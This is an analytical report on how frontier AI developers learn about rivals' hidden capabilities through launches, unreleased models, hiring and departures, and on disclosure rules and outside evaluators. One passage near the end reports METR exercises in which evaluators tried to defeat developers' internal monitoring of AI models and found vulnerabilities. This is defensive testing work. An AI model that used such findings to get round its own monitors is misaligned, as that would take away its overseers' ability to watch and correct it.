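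Independent tests are less precise than they look. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the longest software tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR couldn't tell how much harder the tasks would have to be before the model failed. If these task lengths doubled every four months, the interval would cover about 15 months of progress. The problem remained in November, when METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

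Rivals can also estimate a model's size from how fast it runs. For each word a model writes, the chips must read the parts of the model in use, so a model a third of the size can write up to about three times as fast on the same hardware. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) judges it plausible, based on their speed, that OpenAI's "mini" models are several times smaller than the models they derive from. But a developer can also make a model faster by serving fewer customers on each chip.

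Price is a rougher guide. A low price may mean a model is small and cheap to run, or that its developer is giving up profit to win customers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks AI is more likely to be priced below its value than above it, because open models compete so fiercely.

### A floor but not a ceiling

A launch shows rivals that a developer can build a model at least as good as the one it released, but not how good its best model is. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it ran on GPT-3.5. OpenAI later disclosed that the much stronger GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022.

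The most detailed recent evidence concerns Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR identified three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. In November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* identifies as a variant of Model 3. Anthropic therefore already had Model 4 when rivals could first test a version of Model 3. METR had also tested an earlier version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

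Some internal models never go on sale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data but did not plan to release it. The company described it as one of many exploratory versions. Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

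Leaving out unreleased models can also distort estimates of how fast a developer is improving. Anthropic had estimated from its released models that it was progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. METR estimated 1.9 times, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes to its including unreleased models. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between the two estimates could easily be noise. But Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the faster progress continues when unreleased models are included, whereas the public models alone could suggest that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise improved at its old rate.

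In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources are anonymous, and some want companies to stop training new models, but there is also public evidence. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Results like this let a developer show rivals that it has a stronger model without releasing it.

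There is less public evidence about Google and Meta. METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the spring of 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), but rivals have no such access to one another's internal models.

### Why silence is not a sign of weakness

Rivals first learned about Mythos from a leaked draft announcement, which Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March 2026. In the draft, Anthropic warned about the model's hacking abilities. Two weeks later, Anthropic gave selected companies access but refused to release the model publicly until it had better safeguards (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). In June, it announced Fable 5, a version for wider release (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

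In the meantime, Anthropic put a weaker model, Opus 4.7, on general sale. On the company's own capability index, Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the earlier trend and Mythos scored 5.8 points above it. The gap between the two models equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate of 13.6 points a year, and a rival that looked only at models on general sale would not have seen it.

Governments can also keep a strong model off the market. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by late June under a Commerce Department directive. The next day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted partners at the administration's request, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026).

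OpenAI then slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic was saying at about the same time that its own most capable models didn't need a pause. OpenAI announced in September that it would soon release Astra broadly, but it planned to reserve the strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Ordinary buyers would therefore see only part of what the model could do.

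In each of these cases, the developer held a model back because it was strong. This changes what a rival should infer from the absence of a launch. Suppose Birch thinks there is a 50% chance that Alder has a very strong model. Birch expects Alder to launch within three months 80% of the time if it has a very strong model, and 40% of the time if it has only an ordinary one. If three months pass without a launch, Birch should lower its estimate from 50% to 25%. But if safety problems and government requests mean that Alder would launch a very strong model in that time only 30% of the time, Birch should instead raise its estimate to about 54%.

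Outsiders nevertheless tend to treat frequent launches as a sign of strength. *The Warring States Period*, a 2026 essay for investors, notes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had not kept pace with launches at Anthropic and OpenAI. Its author thought it too soon to write Alphabet off and expected the next Gemini model to show whether the company was still competitive. A strong launch would have settled the question, but after a weak one Alphabet could still have had a better model that it had not released.

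### Learning about a rival and learning from it

A launch can speed up rivals in two ways. Birch may work harder because Alder's model is better than Birch expected (informational pressure). Birch may also copy Alder's methods or train on its model's answers, which makes Birch's research easier. Copying would speed Birch up even if it didn't care whether Alder was ahead.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the estimated speed-up, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that explaining what was driving the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Rivals therefore learned roughly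 how fast Anthropic was improving, but not what was driving the improvement. Anthropic evidently considered its methods more dangerous to share than the estimate, though it also had a commercial reason to keep them secret.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines how developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute might catch up. They could invent better methods, but Epoch AI doubts they would do so faster than richer companies, which can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Their other two options are to reproduce the leaders' methods and train on the leaders' outputs.

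Reproducing a method can be quick. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem before answering), several developers produced their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI suggests there may be a "four-minute mile" effect, in which developers put more effort into a problem once somebody has shown that it can be solved. This effect is hard to classify because rivals don't learn the leader's method, but they are encouraged by a fact about the technology rather than by how far ahead the leader is.

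Followers can also train their own models on a rival model's answers to a huge number of questions, a practice called distillation. About 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, were enough to transfer much of the ability of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to smaller models. The Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Distillation loses some ability, especially in small models. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

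Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could make up for having several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Reproducing a method also requires a new training run, and if that takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. Copying therefore helps followers stay close more than it helps them overtake. The situation is different for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have much more similar amounts of compute and can copy each other.

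Rivals can learn from a restricted release what a model can do, but they have less opportunity to copy it. When Anthropic announced Mythos, everyone learned that it could find tens of thousands of software flaws, but only selected companies could use it. Competitors without access couldn't train on its answers. If they had sped up anyway, that would have been better evidence that the news itself put pressure on them than if they had sped up after an ordinary launch.

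### Four launches and what rivals did next

The table compares what rivals were already planning before four prominent launches with what they did afterwards.

| Launch | Rival's earlier plan | What happened next | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Google had a chatbot but no public launch date | Google opened its Bard chatbot in March 2023 and merged its AI laboratories in April | Earlier release and moved staff, with faster research possible |
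| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | OpenAI planned o3-mini for around the end of January and o3 shortly afterwards | o3-mini came out on 31 January and o3 on 16 April | Moved staff at Meta, but no earlier release of these OpenAI models |
| Gemini 3, November 2025 | OpenAI reportedly planned GPT-5.2 for later in December | GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December | Release perhaps up to three weeks earlier, and moved staff |
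| Mythos, April 2026 | OpenAI was already finishing a similar model | OpenAI planned to limit its model to selected companies | No clear acceleration |

Google's response to ChatGPT is the strongest of the four cases. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" and reassigned staff to build AI products. But Google had first shown LaMDA, the language model behind Bard, in 2021, so it could launch Bard within four months of ChatGPT without inventing a new kind of model.

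The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind could have sped up research. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at the time that it would significantly accelerate the company's progress. The merged laboratory launched the first Gemini model that December, but Google had published no earlier schedule for such a model, so we can't tell how much time the merger saved, if any. It is also unclear whether Google was reacting to abilities OpenAI had kept hidden, because OpenAI was already selling programmers access to similar models before ChatGPT launched. The launch did provide new information about demand, by showing how many people wanted to use a chatbot.

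After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that his company would "pull up some releases". The published release dates don't show that it did. OpenAI had announced its schedule for o3-mini and o3 a month before R1 appeared, and it released o3-mini on time and o3 late. It may have brought forward other products, or the two models might have come out even later without R1.

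Meta's reaction to DeepSeek shows how hard it is to separate information from copying. The Information reported that Meta set up "war rooms" of engineers, some of them to study how DeepSeek had made its models so cheaply. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, along with a description of its methods. If Meta's research sped up as a result, it could have been because DeepSeek had made the work easier. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

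OpenAI declared its own "code red" in December 2025, two weeks after Google launched Gemini 3. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) reports that Altman moved resources from planned products to speed up OpenAI's response. This delayed some products, including advertising and shopping tools. The paper also reports that some employees asked for more time before a release and managers overruled them.

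GPT-5.2 came out only 23 days after Gemini 3, too soon for OpenAI to have planned and trained a major model in response. The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved the launch forward from later in December because of competitive pressure. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products and had an interest in making the launch look unhurried, told reporters that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason for launching that week. Even if The Verge was right, the launch date suggests only that OpenAI shortened the final stage, not that its research sped up. The staff transfers could have sped up later models, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what the schedule for those models would have been without the transfers.

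The timing of the Mythos case is even weaker evidence that launches speed up rivals' development. On the day Anthropic announced the restricted preview, Axios reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model. A weaker source, FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Spud Signal Major AI Capabilities Race*, says that OpenAI had completed the main stage of training a model codenamed Spud and was closing its video app, Sora, to free up compute. If so, OpenAI had finished most of the work before Anthropic's announcement.

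OpenAI started its programme for trusted users in February, two months before Anthropic's restrictions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI*. OpenAI may still have copied Anthropic's restrictions, as that headline suggests, but both companies seem to have reached similar abilities and worried about similar risks at about the same time. OpenAI could also have sped up its later models because of Mythos, but the changes outsiders could see over the following months were mostly restrictions and delays.

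### Do launches cluster?

A few prominent cases can't establish a pattern, because people remember the launches that seemed to provoke a response and forget the rest. A statistical study of release dates would be better evidence, but economists don't seem to have published one that tests whether a launch leads rivals to launch sooner. The leaderboard study described earlier examined how good new models were, not when they came out.

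Qi's preprint predicts that launches will cluster and leaves the testing to future work. In its model, two firms improve their products over time, and the first to launch gets a larger share of the market. In the main numerical example, the first firm gets 70%, and a firm that launches at time t earns

e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)) × its market share

where the middle term is the quality of its product. A firm with no competitor would launch at 2.40, when quality reaches 91% of its maximum. Competition brings the first launch forward to 0.38, when quality is only 32%. Before that, a firm would rather let its rival go first.

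Qi concludes that both firms launch at 0.38, but this doesn't follow from the formula. If they launched together and split the market, each would earn about 0.15. A firm that let its rival launch at 0.38 and waited until 2.40 would earn about 0.21, even with only 30% of the market. The second firm should therefore wait, so the launches should be far apart. The firms in the model also have no private information, so even if real launches did cluster, we couldn't use the model to determine whether developers were responding to what a rival's launch revealed.

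The preprint's examples offer little support for clustering either. It cites GPT-4, the first Gemini and Claude 3 as early evidence, but their releases were spread over a year. Its most striking example is from November 2025, when it says xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released four models within six days, but the dates it gives run from 12 to 24 November.

Four launches in 12 days could be a coincidence. If four developers each launched one model at a random time in every two-month period, all four launches would fall within 12 days of each other in about 2.6% of periods. Over two years, the chance of at least one such cluster would be about 27%, even without counting those that straddled two periods, so someone who looks back for the tightest cluster has a good chance of finding one like this.

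Launches could also cluster for reasons unrelated to rivals' launches. Better chips reach several developers at about the same time, so their next training runs may finish together. Google often saves announcements for its annual developer conference in May, and companies have reason to launch before the December holidays. New methods also spread quickly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three of four measures and also links it to reasoning models.

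Shorter gaps between launches don't prove faster development. Qi notes that OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 but only 4 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The second gap starts at the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 by then, so the gap is a poor measure of how long GPT-4 took to build.

To test whether developers respond to rivals' launches, researchers would need to know what launch date each developer had planned before its rival launched, and when it finished training. They could then compare launches that followed a surprise with launches that followed an expected event, while accounting for chip deliveries and conferences. Leaked schedules and METR's dates for Anthropic's internal models provide some of this data, but there are too few of them for statistical analysis.

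Public test scores are too imprecise to show whether a developer released a model a few weeks early. A rushed model should score slightly below its developer's trend. On Epoch AI's index, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If scores rise by about 14 points a year, as Anthropic's did on its own version of the index, releasing a model three weeks early would lower its score by less than 1 point.

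Two events in 2026 came closer to natural experiments. Rivals learned from the Mythos leak that a strong model existed before they could lose customers to it or copy its outputs, so a sudden change in their plans would have suggested that they were reacting to the information itself. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June removed a competing product but not what rivals had learned about it. If they had then delayed their own launches, the likely reason would have been weaker competition for customers. However, the government was restricting OpenAI's next model that same month, so the effect of the withdrawal would be very hard to isolate.

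## What hiring and departures reveal, and how rivals respond

A launch shows rivals what a developer has finished, while job advertisements can show them what it wants to build next, because it has to find engineers before they can do the work. Hiring a developer's researchers can also speed up a rival directly, since they bring what they have learned with them.

### What job postings show

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined the roles that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were advertising in early March 2026. Sales was the largest category at OpenAI and Anthropic, and its share had risen sharply in a year.

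| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of sales), a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of sales), March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

The small shares for research don't mean research hiring had fallen. OpenAI's 21 chip development roles were 3% of its postings, so it had about 700 postings in total and roughly 50 in research. If it had advertised 300 roles a year earlier, 30 of them in research, its research postings would have grown by two thirds while their share fell from 10% to 7%. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that a single posting may lead to ten hires or none, and that 20 open roles could belong to a large team or to one that doesn't exist yet.

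The postings revealed more about products. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device, including one for an engineer to work on the camera of a battery-powered portable product and another for a researcher to run AI models on the device itself. Two hires in Singapore suggested that it was preparing for manufacturing. OpenAI also had seven robotics openings. Google DeepMind had nine, which pointed to a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. Anthropic was looking for engineers to oversee data centres that other companies would build and lawyers to negotiate the contracts, but it had no openings for chip designers.

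Denain and Hutcheson don't explain how they sorted the roles. They found 21 chip roles at OpenAI, but *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a personal newsletter, found hardware and chip roles only at Google DeepMind. The two analyses may cover different dates or classify the same jobs differently. A rival who relied on the newsletter could have missed OpenAI's chip programme.

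Job postings can also reveal bottlenecks. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) found ByteDance advertising for an expert in Nvidia's software to help run its models. Another ByteDance posting favoured applicants who knew the Chinese chips Ascend and Cambricon. ByteDance was therefore still using Nvidia's chips and exploring alternatives. But Wu and colleagues point out that postings don't show how close Chinese companies are to independence from Nvidia, and that measuring this would require figures for how much compute the companies have and how they use it.

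### What job postings miss

Epoch AI published Denain and Hutcheson's study of job postings on 24 March 2026, two days before news of Anthropic's Mythos model leaked. Anthropic was probably well into training Mythos when Denain and Hutcheson collected the postings, but they found no sign of it. They concluded that the company was concentrating on improving its core products. This was a reasonable reading of the postings, but a rival relying on it would have been unprepared for the strongest model of the spring.

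The roles that came closest to giving a clue about capability were for building training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. One Anthropic team wanted people to create very realistic environments in which a model would work for long periods. A rival could infer which skills Anthropic wanted its future models to have, but not whether the training was working. OpenAI was also recruiting researchers to train models in simulators, so these roles didn't distinguish the two companies.

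A company that wants a camera engineer has to describe the job accurately enough for camera engineers to apply, so it has a reason to be truthful even though a false posting costs almost nothing. It can still use a vague title, leave an advertisement up after filling the job, or recruit privately. According to the newsletter, OpenAI had an alignment team, which works on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, but wasn't publicly hiring for it. Similarly, xAI openly advertised 27 data-labelling roles, while other developers tend to outsource this work or hire for it less visibly.

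Neither Epoch AI study examines whether competitors read job postings or change their plans because of them. Government server logs have shown which companies read their rivals' financial filings, but outsiders have no similar record of who reads a developer's careers page.

### When a senior researcher changes employer

Suppose a well-known researcher leaves Alder for Birch. Birch's offer shows other developers what kind of work Birch wants to do and how much it will pay. They may also infer from the departure that Alder's models are disappointing, or that Birch's prospects look better to someone who has seen Alder's from the inside. Either inference can be wrong. The researcher also brings knowledge to Birch, which can speed up its development even if nobody infers anything from the move.

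Beyond the contents of papers and code, the most sought-after researchers offer judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments and the ability to attract other scientists, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). They also know what failed. If Alder spent three months on a training method that didn't work, a former Alder researcher could save Birch from trying it.

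A new hire from Alder may also know how good its unreleased models are. Confidentiality agreements should stop her from telling Birch, but her advice about what to work on could still reflect what she saw. Birch would learn more from that advice than from any chip contract, at least for the few months before her knowledge went out of date.

Other developers see only that she left, which may tell them very little. Suppose Alder has 50 star researchers, and each has a 5% chance of leaving in any six months when all is well and a 10% chance when the company is in trouble. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one leaves in six months is 92% when all is well and 99% when Alder is in trouble. A rival that had put the chance of trouble at 50% should therefore raise it to only about 52% after seeing a departure. The number of departures is more informative, but many researchers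 may leave at once for a reason unrelated to Alder's models. In 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and their equity could make new employees very rich.

### Meta's recruitment in 2025

In June 2025, Meta recruited researchers for a new "superintelligence" group, named after AI that would far exceed human abilities. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta brought in Alexandr Wang as part of a $14.3 billion deal with his company, Scale AI, and was rumoured to have made offers of $100 million to OpenAI researchers. An internal memo from Zuckerberg named 11 top researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

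Rivals could infer from the size of Meta's offers that it was serious about reaching the frontier and had the money to try. They had no reason to infer that it was hiding a strong model, because offers this large were at least as consistent with weak models as with strong ones. A company unhappy with its models may pay more for new researchers than one with a breakthrough.

Meta's ambition proved real. By September 2026, its Muse Spark 1.3 had overtaken all of Google's models on a widely watched index of AI performance, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). That was more than a year after the recruitment, and Google was having a bad year. Meta had also spent heavily on compute, so the hires alone don't explain the result.

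After Meta hired eight researchers from OpenAI within days, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff he felt as if someone had "broken into our home and stolen something". Axios (2025) reports that he promised to fight to keep OpenAI's talent, within reason. OpenAI said it was adjusting pay and finding creative ways to retain people. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites an engineer who said Google also raised pay for some AI researchers while Meta was making aggressive offers.

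None of this shows that OpenAI or Google developed models faster, though higher pay may have prevented a slowdown by keeping teams together. The higher pay probably didn't take much money from research either. Ten packages of $100 million each would have cost about 6% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year.

Meta itself is more likely to have accelerated, since it spent heavily to catch up. If its rivals' lead prompted this spending, Meta was probably reacting to models it could already test. It could see from those that it was behind, without guessing what OpenAI had in private.

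### Noam Shazeer's move to OpenAI

Noam Shazeer is one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring him back from his own start-up, and he then co-led the development of Gemini. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, according to the Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards, in June 2026. Two days after he announced the move, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on AlphaFold, said he was leaving Google for Anthropic.

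OpenAI's Chen said Shazeer would lead research on model architecture, or the design of the models, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. Rivals could reasonably infer that OpenAI thought better designs were worth pursuing, as well as more chips. But most developers would have been glad to hire him for the same job.

Rivals could also suspect that Google was in trouble, and in the short term they would have been right. Google had promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June. It missed that date and another in July, and still had not released the model in September. Shazeer's departure became public before the first deadline passed, so it gave rivals a slightly earlier warning than the missed deadlines did.

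The reason for the trouble was harder to guess. Google engineers told Nolan that the delays arose because the company had neglected coding the previous summer, while it concentrated on protecting its search business and beating OpenAI's chatbot. Staff attributed the departures to burnout, money offered by rivals and frustration at being behind, among other things. Some had resigned over a Pentagon contract. Even if the cut in compute drove Shazeer out, it wasn't necessarily a sign of decline, because the chips went to another Google project that may have used them better.

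Google disputed that it had a wider problem. It told Axios that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that more than 90% of people offered AI jobs accepted them (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026). These figures come from a company defending its reputation, and they don't show whether it was losing its best people. But they do account for the hundreds of engineers who stay, whom outsiders don't hear about when Nobel laureates resign.

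In early August, Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind, and the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with several other senior researchers. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) concluded from the departures, in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, that Google's chances of having the best model again had "dropped to zero". They had already told clients that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, citing departures from its reinforcement learning teams and the way Google allocated compute.

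Less than eight weeks later, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, and Artificial Analysis, which publishes the performance index, put Google back among the top three laboratories. In late October, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Carbon scored 59, one point more than Claude Opus 5.5 and nine more than Meta's best model. Google had said in the summer that it was already training Gemini 4, but outsiders who could count the departures couldn't see how the training was going.

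Gemini 4's success doesn't prove that the departures were harmless, because Shazeer and the others may have contributed to it before they left. If they did, their absence would affect later models more. Likewise, OpenAI's next few models can't show what it gained from Shazeer. On 9 July, about three weeks after he announced his move, Kan and colleagues reported that OpenAI was working on a much larger model. If Shazeer finds a better architecture, OpenAI will probably use it in a later model, and outsiders will struggle to separate his contribution from everyone else's.

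Google's engineers provide some direct evidence of competitive pressure. One told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time because "it is a race" and people felt they had to catch up. The engineer also said constant overwork usually doesn't go well and people burn out. The pressure seems to have come from Google's weak position in coding rather than from any rival's hiring, and the longer hours may not have produced models any sooner.

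### Hiring compared with chips and launches

Hiring is weaker evidence of hidden capability than a launch, which gives rivals a model to test. It is also harder to measure than compute, because analysts can estimate the number of chips in a data centre from its power but have no similar way to estimate how much 11 researchers will improve a model. Even employers can't be sure what a hire will contribute, as Google found when it paid $2.7 billion for Shazeer and kept him for less than two years.

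Job postings are most useful for anticipating products that need skills the developer lacks. A developer can train a stronger language model with the researchers it already has, but it can't easily build a robot or a camera without hiring new specialists. Rivals are therefore more likely to get early warning of a new kind of product than of a big improvement in an existing one.

Hiring is also weak evidence of informational pressure, because a single hire can change both what rivals believe and what they know how to do. If Birch hires Alder's chief architect and then speeds up, it may be using her methods, acting on what she knows about Alder's progress, or benefiting from the people who followed her. Developers that neither lost nor hired anyone would make a better test, because a transfer of knowledge couldn't explain why they sped up after seeing Birch hire her.

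Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* now includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings. Researchers could use it to check whether either company advertises more roles in a field soon after a rival hires or launches something there. They would still have to rule out that both companies were responding to the same customer demand, and then find out whether the company filled the jobs and finished its models any sooner.

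## Policies that change what rivals know

Suppose Alder has an unreleased model that has doubled the speed of its research. Alder can publish that fact, report it to a regulator, let outside evaluators check it or tell nobody. That choice will partly determine what its rival Birch believes about Alder, and so how fast Birch tries to develop its own models. A government could also limit how fast either company may develop models, without trying to change what Birch believes.

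| Policy | Who learns what | How soon | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Everyone, including rivals, learns general facts about internal models | Weeks or months later | Corrects mistaken beliefs but may alarm rivals |
| Reports to regulators | Officials see details and rivals see nothing | Every three months in California | Lets a government act, with little direct effect on rivals |
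| Outside evaluators | Evaluators see the evidence and the public sees their conclusions | Weeks or months later | Makes claims easier to believe without giving away methods |
| Secrecy | Nobody outside the company learns anything | At launch, or when something leaks | Removes alarming news but leaves rivals guessing |
| Agreed pacing | Each company needs to know whether the others are complying | As soon as possible | Gives companies a reason not to answer a rival by speeding up |
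| Speed limit | A regulator needs to measure each company's progress | Continuously | Caps speed whatever companies believe about each other |

### Public reports on unreleased models

Under current law, information about internal models goes mostly to governments. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own use of AI and to submit a summary every quarter. New York's RAISE Act also requires reports to the state, including notice of serious incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they use a model, including in developing and evaluating other models. But Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies which facts about internal models developers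 should report or publish.

The proposed disclosures fall into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A developer would explain how its internal models relate to the ones it sells, how they score on a few tests of AI research skill, and what share of its internal AI work runs on them. It would describe the tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. It would also report whether it had tried to defeat its own safeguards, who can use the models, and which uses it prohibits.

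Some of the facts most useful for oversight would also be very useful to rivals. If the share of Alder's internal AI work that runs on an unreleased model rises from 20% to 80%, the public learns that Alder now relies heavily on a model no outsider has tested, and its rival Birch learns that Alder's own engineers prefer this model to anything Alder sells. That preference is much better evidence of a strong hidden model than a chip order. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer reveals a big shift of compute to internal use, competitors may feel compelled to speed up their own automated research.

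They would therefore give sensitive details to auditors and regulators and publish only summaries, some after a short delay. But a delay that protects a developer also leaves the public with old information. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026, so at the end of October a 90-day delay could have hidden two of them.

Developers already publish some of this voluntarily. Anthropic released detailed test scores for Mythos before the model was generally available, and reported that it made staff four times as productive on average. Nobody seems to have studied whether such disclosures affect how fast rivals develop. Charnock and colleagues want the disclosures for oversight and don't claim that publishing them would slow any developer down.

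### Telling evaluators but not rivals

A developer can show outsiders much more if its competitors won't see it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast they were progressing. METR wrote each company a confidential report, and each company approved what METR could publish about it.

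Evaluators have since worked inside the companies. METR lists two three-week exercises in which its staff tried to defeat a developer's internal monitoring. One was at Anthropic, and the other, which included a Redwood Research employee, was at OpenAI. Both found new vulnerabilities. Anthropic then gave six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Under the terms Anthropic announced in October, it can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

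Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but Mother Jones objects that the arrangement is far less independent because each company decides what access to give. METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at those companies. While METR was assessing Anthropic's research, Anthropic offered a job to one co-author of the assessment, who declined it. METR now requires staff in that position to withdraw from the work.

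*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators who review several companies could inadvertently carry know-how from one to another. It suggests precautions from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and reading rooms on company premises. These can stop evaluators from taking documents away, but they will still remember which methods failed at one company when they start work at the next. Hackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

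Evaluators could make it easier for companies to slow down together, though they can't order any company to do so. Restraint is easier to sustain when rivals detect breaches quickly, and an evaluator inside both Alder and Birch could tell each whether the other was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing either's methods. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish describes embedded evaluators as part of the company's commitment to pacing, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. Developers have not yet publicly agreed on a pace for evaluators to check.

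### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research is the clearest case so far of an evaluator publishing a sensitive conclusion but not most of the evidence for it. Anthropic gave METR internal test scores, figures on training efficiency, compute and staffing, and about 15 interviews. According to Zvi, METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted material.

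METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but its team was not unanimous, and it said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Its estimate of 1.9 from test scores depends on assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks varies. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a consultant's commentary (Brinsa, 2026), other assumptions give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

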